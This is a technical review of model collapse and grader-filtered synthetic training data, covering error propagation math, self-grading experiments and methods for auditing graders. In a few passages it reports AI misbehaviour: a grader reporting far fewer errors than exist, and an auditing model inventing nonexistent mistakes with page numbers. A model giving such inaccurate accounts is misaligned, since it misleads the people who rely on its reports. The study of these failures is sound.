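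The paper describes three stages. The model mostly keeps its knowledge at first, then gives well-formed answers that are increasingly wrong, and finally stops producing usable answers. With 25% synthetic text, the second stage began late in the 15 generations, and with 50% it began around the middle. With 100%, it began early and soon gave way to the third stage.

One question asked what the Spanish wanted in the Americas, and the correct option was to expand their territory. With 25% synthetic text, the model still answered correctly in generation 4. By generation 6 it had switched to "Escaping oppression at home", with a probability of 94%, and generated a claim that the passage explicitly supported this answer. With 100% synthetic text, it was producing repetitive fragments by generation 4. A filter that checks the format would reject the fragments but pass the confident wrong answer.

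Automatic checks of meaning can also fail. Keisha and colleagues used a model to score how well each answer followed from the correct one. In the run with 100% synthetic text, the scores rose in late generations even though the answers were gibberish, because the gibberish happened to share words with the correct answers.

Training on text about the tested subject slowed the decline. When the Wikipedia passages were about world religions, accuracy on that subject fell by 0.054 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.837 points for general passages. Over 15 generations, that is a loss of about 0.8 points instead of 12.6. Keisha and colleagues describe this as a 15-fold improvement, but the ratio is imprecise because one of the rates is close to zero. They tested subject-specific text for only one subject and found no benefit for others.

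The experiment is a useful demonstration that accuracy can fall before fluency does, but its numbers are uncertain:

- With 100 questions per subject, a single score near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points.
- The model was small and got no more than about half the questions right to begin with, while guessing would give 25%.
- There was no run with 0% synthetic text, so some of the decline may come from repeatedly training a chat model on fragments of Wikipedia. The faster decline at higher synthetic shares suggests that this is not the whole cause.
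- An appendix reverses the definition of the synthetic share, and average scores listed for one experiment (41% to 72%) are higher than anything in its graph.

### A test with invented facts

Le invented 2,000 people and assigned each a home in one of 50 cities, to control which facts the models could learn. Some people appeared hundreds of times in each training set and others about once. OPT-125m learned these facts from simple sentences such as "X lives in Y." In each of ten generations, the training text mixed new, true sentences with text generated by the previous model. One version restarted each generation from the original OPT-125m, while the other continued from the previous generation's weights and so kept some of what that model had learned.

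| New, true text in each generation | Accuracy when restarting | Accuracy when continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 81% |

These are averages over generations 6 to 10. Models trained only on new, true text scored 55%. Restarted models scored much lower, even when half of their text was new and true. Models that continued from earlier weights could score higher than 55%, because each one added facts to those it already had. Le did not train models on the true portion alone, so some of the loss after restarting may be due to having fewer true sentences rather than to harm from the synthetic ones.

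The test also connects the loss of rare content to factual error. Le scored the city the model rated most probable, so a model that had forgotten where someone lived still gave an answer, usually a wrong one. The score doesn't distinguish a false belief from a wrong guess, but a generator that writes out either one produces a false sentence, which the next model may learn.

Le then let facts change. When 40% of the people moved between generations and 30% of the text was new and true, restarted models named the right city for 12% of people and an outdated one for 8%. Models that continued from earlier weights named the right city for 28% and an outdated one for 21%. With only new text, accuracy stayed near 53%, and at most 3% of answers were outdated. Accurate copying can therefore also spread errors, as when a model repeats an old description of a school district that has since merged.

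A short equation describes both kinds of loss. Let q_t be the share of facts that generation t knows:

q_{t+1} = a + (1 − a)s(1 − u)q_t

Here a is the share of facts that the new text supplies, s is the chance that copying preserves a fact, and u is the chance that a fact changes in each generation. If new text supplies 30% of facts and copying preserves 80%, knowledge settles at 68% in an unchanging world and at about 60% if one fact in ten changes each generation. With no new text, knowledge falls to zero. When Le measured a and s in the unchanging world, the equation predicted accuracy on less common facts in the changing world to within about 2 percentage points on average, but only for restarted models. The equation leaves out new falsehoods that a model invents, and real facts are more varied than home cities.

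### Medical records and continued pre-training

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes how models lost rare content when trained repeatedly on their own synthetic clinical text. In an experiment based on 216,307 radiology reports, the output became formulaic, and a measure of repeated words rose by 51.4%. In eye-clinic notes, the codes for several related conditions that can lead to glaucoma became rarer. By the fourth generation, the distinctions between these conditions, which doctors need to choose a treatment, had largely disappeared. A grader that checks only the claims in a note could miss this loss, as it could miss other omissions.

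*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, by Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, studied continued pre-training, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a large body of text. Accuracy fell consistently over repeated rounds when most of the text was synthetic, and realistic curation of the synthetic text only partly reduced the decline. Because continued pre-training is closer to commercial practice than the small fine-tuning experiments, this is better evidence that the problem can arise in ordinary training. However, a general drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model has forgotten facts.

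### What developers can do with real data

Keeping the original documents is easy and clearly helps, but the share of real text should also stay steady. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* compares schedules that use the same total amount of real data and proves, for a simple statistical model, that a constant share in every generation works better than a shrinking one. If developers only add synthetic text to the existing data, the real share shrinks unless they also add new real text or give the original text more weight.

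Whether a fact survives repeated training depends on the share of real text among the passages about that fact, not the share in the whole dataset. A developer might keep equal amounts of real and synthetic text in its dataset but have only one real page about Ashby Falls and ten rewrites of it. If eight of the rewrites give the wrong date, 1874, the true date appears in only 3 of the 11 texts.

Standard training metrics can also miss the early stages of collapse. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) repeatedly on its own text. Over the first two generations, perplexity on real text improved from 30.9 to 23.0, even though the model's predictions were already becoming less varied. By the tenth generation, perplexity had reached 208, compared with 29.7 when 10% of the text was real. Zhang did not test facts, but the result suggests that developers should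 test rare facts directly in every generation rather than rely on perplexity.

New human text may not be an independent source of facts either. If someone asks a language model when settlers founded Ashby Falls and posts its answer online, 1874 appears on the web under a human name. In Le's theoretical model of this process, people look facts up only while doing so benefits them more than asking the language model, which becomes less accurate unless someone keeps looking facts up. Le did not test this with real users. If old and new text contain the same false claim, keeping the old text or collecting more new text won't remove it, so developers still need a filter that uses outside evidence. The filter's own mistakes then affect every later generation.

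## What repeated training converges to when a grader filters the data

The grader in the earlier example has wrongly learned that Ashby Falls was founded in 1874. It accepts 90% of the texts that give this date but only 30% of those that give the correct date, 1847. In the first batch, 20% of the texts give the wrong date. A new student trains on the accepted texts, reproduces the two dates in the same proportions, and writes the next batch for the same grader.

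Each generation multiplies the odds of the false date by ψ/φ, which is 3 for this grader. If o₀ is the odds at the start, the odds after t generations are

o_t = (ψ/φ)^t × o₀

With the town-history grader, ψ/φ is 0.42 and the error shrinks instead.

| Generation | Share of texts with the false date, ψ/φ = 3 | Share with the false date, ψ/φ = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 9.5% |
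| 2 | 69% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 87% | 1.8% |

This is an illustration, and it depends on several assumptions:

- The texts give only these two dates, and there are enough of them that chance plays no part.
- The student reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly.
- Each student learns about the town only from the latest accepted texts.
- φ and ψ stay the same in every generation.

The second assumption matters a great deal. A student that always gives the most common date in its training data would write 1847, because the false date, 1874, makes up only 43% of the accepted texts. The error would disappear after one generation. If the false date had started above 25%, this grader's breakdown point, the same student would write 1874 every time.

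Adding real text slows the spread of the false date but may not stop it. If unfiltered pages with the correct date make up 10% of the training texts about the town in every generation, the false date's share settles at 85%. It falls to zero only if such pages make up at least two thirds (1 − φ/ψ) of those texts.

If the grader has learned neither date, the balance between them shifts only by chance, as it does without a filter.

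A dataset usually contains facts of all these kinds. Suppose ψ/φ is 0.42 for 95% of the facts and 3 for the other 5%, every fact starts with a 20% error share, and the developer requests the same number of answers about each fact. The overall error rate falls to about 6% after three generations and eventually settles at 5%, when every answer about the 5% of facts with the higher ratio is wrong and all other answers are correct. The acceptance rate doesn't reveal these errors. For texts about Ashby Falls, it rises from 42% in the first batch to 82% in the fourth, because the student increasingly writes what the grader accepts.

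### Convergence to the grader's own estimate

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved a similar result for linear regression. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Real data follow the rule y = xᵀθ* + noise. Here x describes an item, y is the number to predict, and θ* is the list of true weights. The first model estimates θ* from n₀ real examples.
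2. The model generates new answers by adding random noise to its predictions.
3. The grader accepts an answer if |y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c. The weights θ_c are the grader's own estimate, r sets how far an answer may stray from it, and σ_c allows for noise.
4. The next model trains only on the accepted answers, and the cycle repeats.

The grader returns only a yes or a no. Its bias is the distance between the true value, θ*, and θ_c, the center of the range of values counted as plausible. Yi and colleagues assume that this distance is at most r, the radius of the range, so the true value always lies within it.

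The simplest version of the model estimates a single average. In the earlier example, the region's founding years average 1850, and an estimate from 100 real dates is typically off by 2 years. The grader accepts only years within a range centered on 1853, three years too late. The table gives the typical error of each later estimate if the supply of generated dates is unlimited.

| Generation | Loose grader (accepts 1823 to 1883) | Strict grader (accepts 1833 to 1873) |
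|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 1 | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 2.2 years | 2.8 years |
| Long run | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |

The filter cuts off dates at both ends, which reduces the influence of the first model's random error on the new average. It also pulls the average toward 1853. With the loose grader, the reduction in random error is larger than this pull at first, so the estimate improves for one generation before it gets worse.

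For one generation, Yi and colleagues express this trade as a formula. Measured in units of the noise variance, the expected squared error is approximately

m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀

compared with 1/n₀ for the first model. Here n₁ is the number of accepted answers, m₁ measures how far the filter pulls the average off target, m₂ is the fraction of the variance left after filtering, and m₃ measures how lopsided the accepted answers are. An unbiased grader has m₁ = 0, and m₂ is always below 1, so with enough accepted answers filtering always helps. A biased grader adds m₁², which no amount of generated data removes.

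Over many generations, the bias determines where the model ends up. Yi and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the model's weights and θ_c shrinks by at least a constant factor each generation, apart from sampling noise. The grader's strictness affects only how fast the weights approach θ_c. They reach it exactly only if the number of accepted answers also keeps growing; otherwise they keep fluctuating near it. Without a filter, the weights drift in no consistent direction.

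A biased grader can still make a model permanently more accurate. If the range in the example were centered on 1851, the long-run error would be 1 year, half the initial error. One-sided filters are more dangerous. In an appendix, Yi and colleagues show that a grader with an upper limit but no lower one eventually drives the estimate below any given value. For example, a check that rejected founding dates after 1880 but accepted all earlier ones would keep making the average earlier.

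Yi and colleagues' proof assumes that a single correct set of weights exists, which they acknowledge may not be true of language. Facts about a town also differ from points on a line, because a text can give a date as 1847 or 1874 without ever giving one halfway between. The odds calculation describes that case better, and there too the outcome depends on which version the grader accepts more often.

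### Experiments with digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested their prediction on a model that draws handwritten digits, starting with only 500 real images. The grader was a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, and in each generation it kept the 10% of new images of each digit that looked most real.

After 40 generations with a grader trained on 60,000 real images, the best model reached an FID of 21.17. FID measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. A model trained directly on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without filtering, the images deteriorated badly. Graders trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with the weakest graders, quality stalled early or declined.

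A second measure, which tests how well the model accounts for real images it was not trained on, improved for the first 10 to 15 generations and then worsened. It ended at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real images (lower is again better). The digits kept getting sharper even as this measure worsened, because the grader rewarded realism and tended to reject unusual shapes that are hard to draw.

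The language experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a small model first trained on an eighth of a collection of news articles with human-written summaries. In each of 15 generations, the model summarized the training articles, and the filter kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. The model's word-overlap score rose over the early generations and then leveled off. Without a filter, the score fluctuated around its starting value.

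This experiment did not test a model grader, because the human summaries served as an outside check. It also did not test factual accuracy. A summary that gave 1874 instead of 1847 would lose credit for only one word, and the final evaluation used the same measure as the filter.

### What a perfect grader can and cannot correct

Sheen and Zhou studied repeated filtering with a grader that knows the right answers and has no bias. Repeated training then moves toward the truth, and their analysis shows how quickly. Let δ be the largest error the grader accepts and σ̃ the amount of randomness in the generated answers. If δ is small compared with σ̃ and enough answers pass, each generation leaves at most

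2(δ/σ̃)⁴ / 9

of the squared error inherited from the first model. Halving δ therefore reduces this fraction to a sixteenth of its previous value. Some sampling error remains, in proportion to dδσ̃/m, where d is the number of weights and m is the number of answers generated each time.

A loose check reduces error very slowly, even when it is never wrong. The number of generations needed to reduce the initial error by a fixed proportion is at least proportional to (δ/σ̃)², so making the threshold δ ten times looser can multiply that number by about 100. Yi and colleagues are right that strictness does not change what the model converges to, but a model trained for only a few generations may never get close to that point.

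The randomness matters because the grader can only choose among the answers it receives. If the model's answers hardly vary, a strict filter mostly keeps the questions the model already answered well, and the model learns little from training on them. Sheen and Zhou saw the same pattern in a one-generation test on real data, in which a model predicted how similar people would judge two sentences to be. Checking the predictions against the human ratings worked best with a moderate amount of randomness.

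The same limit applies to facts. If a generator writes the false date 1874 in every text about Ashby Falls, a perfect grader rejects all of those texts. This keeps the false date out of the data, but the next student has no text from which to learn the true one.

### A loop with a language model as grader

In the experiments by Yi and colleagues, the grader stayed useful partly because it had more knowledge than the generator. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, built a loop with a more typical grader. The student model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o-mini judged the solutions without access to the reference answers. A teacher model replaced each rejected solution, and the student trained on the replacements.

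In each generation, the grader marked about 3% of the answers that users would receive as wrong, but 14% to 32% were wrong when checked against the reference answers. The error rate of a student that received no further training stayed near 13%, so the loop made the model worse while the grader's estimate barely changed. The researchers ran the experiment only once, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two error rates.

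This loop differs from ordinary filtering because the student trains on corrected answers instead of accepted ones. An error that the grader accepts is never corrected, so Rajput and colleagues argue that the error rate tends toward a floor of about pψ, with both values taken from before training. For a generator that is wrong 20% of the time and a grader with a ψ of 40%, the floor would be 8% of all answers. The rate could fall lower if learning from corrected mistakes also fixed some uncorrected ones, and it would stay higher if the student also trained on accepted answers.

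The experiment could not test this floor on real models, because no version of the loop improved the student. With every teacher tested, the student got worse and eventually failed completely, partly because training on the hardest problems in an unfamiliar style broke its answer format. This is good evidence that a grader can fail to detect a student's decline, but it is only weak evidence about where a successful loop would level off.

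Rajput and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that ψ stays constant. They found, as Zhou and colleagues did, that ψ was higher for stronger generators. With the same grader, it was 12% for a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% for one with 14 billion. They compared different models, not successive generations of one model, but ψ might also rise as a single student improves through training. If ψ for the town-history grader rose from 40% to 80%, ψ/φ would rise from 0.42 to 0.84, and errors would disappear much more slowly.

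### Code models that review their own work

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared self-grading with outside checks over five generations. They used four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each generation, the model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. There were five versions of the filter:

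- **No review** kept every program.
- **The compile check** kept programs that Python could compile.
- **The length and repetition check** kept programs of at least 50 tokens without too much repeated text.
- **Perplexity** kept the quarter of the programs that the model itself found most predictable.
- **Self-scoring** asked the model whether each program was good or bad and kept the quarter with the strongest preference for "good".

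The compile check and the length and repetition check are outside checks, since their rules stay fixed as the model changes. But neither tests whether a program does what the prompt asked. They correspond to a format check on question-and-answer pairs, which would accept an answer with a false founding date.

The table gives the share of problems solved on two sets of short programming exercises, before the first generation and after the fifth. The best final score in each row is in bold.

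| Model and test | Start | No review | Compile | Length and repetition | Perplexity | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% | **10.4%** |
| StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | 27.4% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 9.2% | 8.5% | **12.2%** |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 8.5% | **12.2%** |
| Code Llama, HumanEval+ | 28.7% | 13.4% | **17.1%** | 11.0% | 13.4% | 15.9% |
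| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4% | 1.9% | 3.4% | **6.9%** | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| StarCoder2, MBPP+ | 49.2% | **17.2%** | 7.4% | 9.8% | 11.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 58.2% | 8.2% | **12.7%** | 9.8% | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| Code Llama, MBPP+ | 38.8% | **21.4%** | 9.0% | 13.2% | 17.5% | 14.8% |

Every model ended well below its starting score under every filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable repeated training needs outside verification, but these results do not show that it was enough, or even that it was better. Self-scoring gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. On MBPP+ it was never the best, and training without a filter gave the best result for two models.

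Self-scoring's lead on HumanEval+ may also be chance. The lead is only three or four of the test's 164 problems, and each condition had one training run. One generation earlier, self-scoring was not the best filter for any of those three models, and for SantaCoder it was the worst. Another experiment, in which the researchers randomly flipped a share of an outside check's decisions, suggests how much such runs can vary. The model kept 23% of its original HumanEval score with no decisions flipped, 4% with 5% flipped, and 26% with 20% flipped.

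In the fifth generation of Qwen2.5-Coder, about 90% of the programs selected by the outside compile check ran, compared with 33% without review and 32% with self-scoring. The model still lost most of its ability to solve problems. Adding 250 fresh, verified programs to each set of 5,000 did not help in the one test that tried it. The model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% for the same filter without the fresh code. No condition used only human-written code, so some of the decline may come from repeated training on so few examples.

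### When a filter stops filtering

Song and colleagues also offer a theorem about how self-grading fails. Let p(c) be the chance that the model writes program c, and r(c) the chance that the grader accepts it. The share of c among accepted programs is

p(c)r(c) / Σ p(c′)r(c′)

where the sum covers every program c′ the model might write. If r is the same for all of them, it cancels, and the share is simply p(c). Training on accepted programs is then identical to training without a filter. In other words, ψ/φ is 1.

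The theorem is correct, but its main assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion. It assumes that the grader has already stopped distinguishing between the programs the model writes, and the conclusion then follows in one line of algebra. It does not prove that self-grading leads to this state. The result is also not specific to self-grading, since a compile check filters nothing once every program compiles. With Qwen2.5-Coder, about 90% of new programs passed that check by the fifth generation.

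Experiments are needed to show whether self-grading drifts toward this state. Song and colleagues suggest that as a model's output narrows to one style, its preference for that style makes it approve worse and worse code. They call self-scoring the clearest case and report that its acceptance scores rose while correctness fell. However, that filter always keeps exactly a quarter of the programs, and the paper's tables do not include the scores.

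The tables show that the perplexity filter accepted a growing share of SantaCoder's programs, from 16.7% in the first generation to 23.5% in the fifth. Over the same period, the model's HumanEval+ score fell from 7.9% to 6.1% and its MBPP+ score from 14.3% to 3.2%. The filter accepted a larger share of programs as the model got worse, which is the pattern to worry about, but it still rejected more than three quarters of them.

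A companion result describes when self-grading would be safe. Suppose the model's chance of accepting a program never differs from an outside reviewer's by more than ε, and the reviewer accepts at least a share z₀ of what the model writes. The proportions of programs in the training data would then differ between the two graders by at most 2ε/z₀ in total. With ε at 5% and z₀ at 50%, that total is 0.2, which means at most a tenth of the training data would differ. But ε is the worst disagreement over all possible programs, so a single program that the reviewer always rejects and the model always accepts makes the guarantee useless, as one shared misconception would for facts.

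### Why other work on verification is more optimistic

Many researchers describe verification as a solution to model collapse. *Ambient Dataloops* (2026), on using generative models to clean noisy datasets, cites earlier work, including a study by Feng and colleagues, as showing that a verifier can prevent collapse. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) contrasts closed loops, in which a model's errors reinforce themselves, with successful ones that rely on strict verifiers or stable outside references. These claims are compatible with the failures above because the studies make different assumptions.

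The most important difference is the information the grader has that the generator lacks. In the digit experiment, the best grader was trained on 120 times as many real images as the first generator. When Yi and colleagues started with a generator trained on all 60,000 real images, the same filtering prevented collapse but brought no improvement. Self-grading normally adds no new facts, and a compile check adds information only about syntax.

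The kind of mistake also matters, because the theorem by Feng and colleagues requires independent verdicts. A grader that has learned the wrong year for the town, 1874, makes the same mistake on every text about it, so more data or more generations give the mistake more chances to spread.

Many of the encouraging results also cover only one generation. Feng and colleagues filtered the data once and trained once, and Yi and colleagues predict that a slightly biased grader helps most in that first generation. An early improvement is therefore weak evidence about later generations.

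*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that the quality of the check limits how far such loops can improve a model. It ranks program execution and formal proofs highest, learned judges lower, and a model's own internal signals lowest. This ranking is reasonable, but the code experiment shows that it depends on what the check tests. Compiling a program is a reliable outside check that it is valid Python, but gives little evidence that it solves the problem.

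Human selection can also steer training toward the wrong target. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) summarizes earlier proofs that a model can converge to whatever earns the highest average human rating if people select the outputs they prefer in every generation. Readers who enjoy the legend of the shipwrecked sailor could make it the model's standard account of how Ashby Falls began. The paper extends the analysis to several models that train on one another's output, and finds that under some conditions, more human selection makes a model match human preferences less closely in the long run.

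The version of a fact that a dataset converges to therefore depends on the pipeline. When a grader compares each rewrite with its source page, repeated filtering should move the dataset toward the page's version, including any errors. In Self-Instruct without outside evidence, filtering should move the dataset toward the version the grader has learned, if it has learned one.

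## Where to check for surviving errors

To find errors that survive filtering, a developer needs audit points, which are places in the pipeline where someone measures errors against evidence other than the grader's judgments. For example, if the grader passes a wrong founding date for the town of Ashby Falls, someone could find the error by checking a town record. The filter's acceptance rate can't reveal it, because that rate comes from the same grader. Audit points range from the source documents to the trained student model, and an error that is hard to see at one may be obvious at another.

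### Source documents

Before rewriting web pages, a developer can check what share of the pages' claims are false or out of date. This requires independent evidence, such as county records. The check catches errors that a source-based grader passes because the source contains them, but not errors the generator adds later. Looking up claims by hand is slow, but correcting a page keeps its errors out of all its rewrites, so it makes sense to start with the pages that the pipeline will rewrite most often.

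In 2025, models were poor at finding errors in published papers. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 83 papers with errors serious enough to have prompted a correction or retraction. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of any model's findings were right. Current models would probably do better.

A language model may also have written the source page, which would make it weaker evidence. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for detecting synthetic text in a large body of documents. The score is the distance between a text and known human writing, based on vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is.

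The tests so far are very small. On 36 artificial collections, the score rose with the share of synthetic text (a rank correlation of 0.93), but a measure of vocabulary alone tracked that share slightly better (0.97). The synthetic text consisted of repetitive templates, which are easy to spot by vocabulary. Scoring a billion tokens would take roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours on one processor core, or about 62% less if a quick first pass selected the doubtful documents. Myakala and colleagues did not measure how long scoring takes on graphics processors.

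They also removed the highest-scoring text and trained a small model on the rest to test how well it learned eight invented facts. The model had already learned at least seven of them from the unpruned text, so pruning had little room to improve the result. Pruning more than the actual share of synthetic text deleted some of the facts. SynthSentry does not check whether text is true, so it could flag an accurate rewrite and pass a human-written page that wrongly gives 1874.

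### The generator's output, claim by claim

Before filtering, a developer can split a sample of generated texts into claims and compare each with its source. This catches transposed digits and invented names but misses errors copied from the source and omissions. It takes about one model call per claim. If people also check part of the sample against independent evidence, the developer can estimate p, the share of items that are wrong.

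*Mycelium*, a review of tests for hallucination detectors (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), points out that the measured error rate depends on how the checker splits the text into claims. "Settlers from Ohio founded Ashby Falls in 1874" could count as one wrong claim, for an error rate of 100%, or as two claims, one of them right, for an error rate of 50%. A developer who compares two generators therefore needs to use the same splitting rule for both.

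A model that checks claims may also invent errors. Parekh and colleagues planted mistakes in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 18 of 30 mistakes in batches of three and seven papers, but only 4 of 144 in six batches of eight. In the batches of eight, it also reported mistakes that did not exist, such as a "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers and explanations for them. The researchers attribute the drop to scale, but a batch of eight is hardly larger than a batch of seven. The model had to fetch the papers from links and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have failed to open them.

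The developer should put the text directly into the prompt and use a program to confirm that every passage the checker quotes appears in the document. This check takes almost no extra work and would have rejected all of the invented mistakes, though it would not catch a bad judgment about a real quotation.

When there is no source to check against, disagreement between a model's repeated answers can point to doubtful items, but it does not reliably estimate p. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) confirms that errors a model repeats in the same form are harder to detect this way. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) recommends checking confident false beliefs against external evidence.

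### The grader, tested with planted errors

Because testers know where the planted errors are, they can use them to measure φ and ψ in four steps:

1. People confirm several hundred claims from the kind of text the pipeline produces.
2. A program or a person changes one detail in 200 of them, imitating the generator's usual mistakes.
3. The grader judges the changed claims, mixed with unchanged ones, under the same prompt and with the same evidence as in the real filter.
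4. The share of changed claims it accepts is an estimate of ψ, and the share of unchanged claims it accepts is an estimate of φ.

According to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), testers plant errors instead of collecting natural ones because natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label. If 10% of items are wrong, people would have to check about 2,000 items to find 200 errors. Planting 200 errors takes perhaps a day's work plus a few hundred calls to the grader.

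Suppose 30 of the 200 planted errors pass. The estimate of ψ is 15%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 5 percentage points.

If p is 10% and φ is 95%, the surviving error rate is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.855), or about 1.7%. The margin for ψ alone gives a range of about 1.2% to 2.3%.

An average can hide a type of error that the grader never catches. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A set of written rules caught 71%, a majority vote of language-model judges caught 87%, and the rules and judges together caught 97%. The rules also flagged naturally occurring skipped checks in 9 of 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In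 those 9, the agent was right to order nothing but had never looked up the result that justified this. A factual audit should likewise report ψ separately for each type of error, such as dates, names and lost hedges.

Some developers check a grader by reviewing its verdicts on real outputs instead. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) describes a review of 100 verdicts per grader on mathematics problems. It reports false positive rates of 15% for Gemma-2-27b, 4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0% for GPT-4o, though GPT-4o rejected some right answers. All the mistakes involved units, so the review took little work and still found a specific weakness. However, 100 verdicts may include few wrong answers. If 30 of the answers were wrong and a grader accepted none of them, its true ψ (the rate at which it accepts wrong answers) could still be almost 10%. *The Curious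 Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) describes a larger check, on 500 single facts, which found the grader 92% to 94% accurate, but overall accuracy does not determine ψ.

The grader's objections to unchanged claims also need checking. Parekh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which most of the problems that models flagged, but that nobody had planted, were real mistakes in the original papers. Counting such mistakes as false alarms would make φ look too low.

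Planted errors rarely expose an error that the generator and grader have both learned. Suppose both models have learned the wrong date for an event, 1874. The grader would reject a planted date of 1862, and the test would record a success. The test would reveal the problem only if the tester planted 1874, and the tester has no reason to choose that date.

### Why planted errors can be easier to find

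A tester who plants an error usually changes only one detail, which may then clash with the surrounding text. When a generator gets a date wrong, it may write a whole paragraph that fits the wrong date. Testers also tend to choose errors that are easy to make or describe, while a generator's own errors are details to which it assigned high probability.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) compared how often models recognize planted and natural mistakes. They trained small models on solutions to multiplication problems and Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained planted mistakes followed by an admission and a correction. They then showed each model partial solutions ending in either a planted mistake or a natural one, made by a version of the model trained only on clean solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized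 94% of planted mistakes and 8% of natural ones. For Gemma 3 on multiplication, the figures were 83% and 20%. The smallest drop was from 100% to 78%, for Qwen2.5 on multiplication.

For multiplication, the program that planted mistakes could reproduce at least 95% of the natural ones exactly, so unrealistic planted mistakes do not explain the result well. Wu and colleagues argue that natural mistakes depend on context, which suggests that planted errors must also appear where a model would tend to make them. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were learning to correct themselves, so the gap may be much smaller for a large grader that has a source to check against.

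Crude planted errors can make a weak detector look perfect. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that measure how close in meaning an answer is to a retrieved text. When the wrong answers came from other questions, the detectors raised no false alarms. On subtle errors written by ChatGPT, the same methods flagged every correct answer too. GPT-4, used as a judge, found 67% of the subtle errors with 7% false alarms. The paper calls the ChatGPT errors real, but Belikova and Rykov classify the dataset as synthetic because it consists of hallucinations generated for the purpose. Planted errors therefore vary widely in difficulty.

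There is some evidence that planted errors are a good substitute for real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector trained only on errors planted in peer reviews of scientific papers. On 1,161 real reviews, it found all 20 errors that people had identified. However, it also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, about 250 false alarms, and a detector that flags so many reviews is likely to miss few errors.

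If ψ is 15% for planted errors but 40% for the generator's own errors, the surviving error rate in the earlier calculation is 4.5% instead of 1.7%. The best remedy is to also test the grader on natural errors. *OptArgus* (2026), on detecting errors in optimization models written by language models, uses planted errors to test whether a detector can locate a known fault. It uses a separate set of 6,292 natural outputs to test the detector on a realistic mix. Experts did not sort the natural errors into fine subtypes, partly because one output can contain several connected mistakes.

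A cheaper option is to get the generator to make its own mistakes. Belikova and Rykov describe a dataset whose makers withheld the text needed to answer each question, so that models would guess. A developer could ask the generator about Ashby Falls without showing it the page, then use the page to find the wrong answers. This would collect errors the generator is likely to make, but it would overrepresent those caused by missing information.

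### Alarms for graders that disagree

A developer can sometimes prove from two graders' verdicts that at least one grader is unreliable, without knowing which answers are right. Suppose the developer requires each grader to accept more than half of the right answers and reject more than half of the wrong ones. If both judge the same 100 answers, and one accepts 90 while the other accepts 30, at least one of them fails that requirement.

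- The lenient grader rejected only 10 answers. To have caught more than half of the wrong ones, there must be fewer than 20 wrong answers.
- The strict grader accepted only 30. To have accepted more than half of the right ones, there must be fewer than 60 right answers.

Together that allows fewer than 80 answers, but there are 100, so at least one grader fails the requirement.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into a general test. A program goes through every possible number of right and wrong answers and raises an alarm if none of them would let every grader meet the requirement. The alarm is never false, provided a correct answer key exists. The only demonstration, on 25 comparisons between chatbot replies judged by GPT-4 and a panel of people, raised an alarm.

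The method takes almost no extra work if a pipeline already has two graders. It cannot identify which grader is bad, and it cannot detect mistakes that both graders make, which are common because graders' errors are correlated. The demonstration also used a very low standard of 50%, which two graders with a ψ of 40% would normally pass.

### The accepted set

The most direct way to measure the surviving error rate is to have people check a random sample of accepted items against sources. This check catches any type of error that the sources can expose, including false beliefs that the models share. It misses true claims that the filter rejected and errors that the checkers overlook.

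If 1% of accepted items were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding no errors in such a sample therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For any large sample of n items with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. The last column of the table assumes ten minutes per item.

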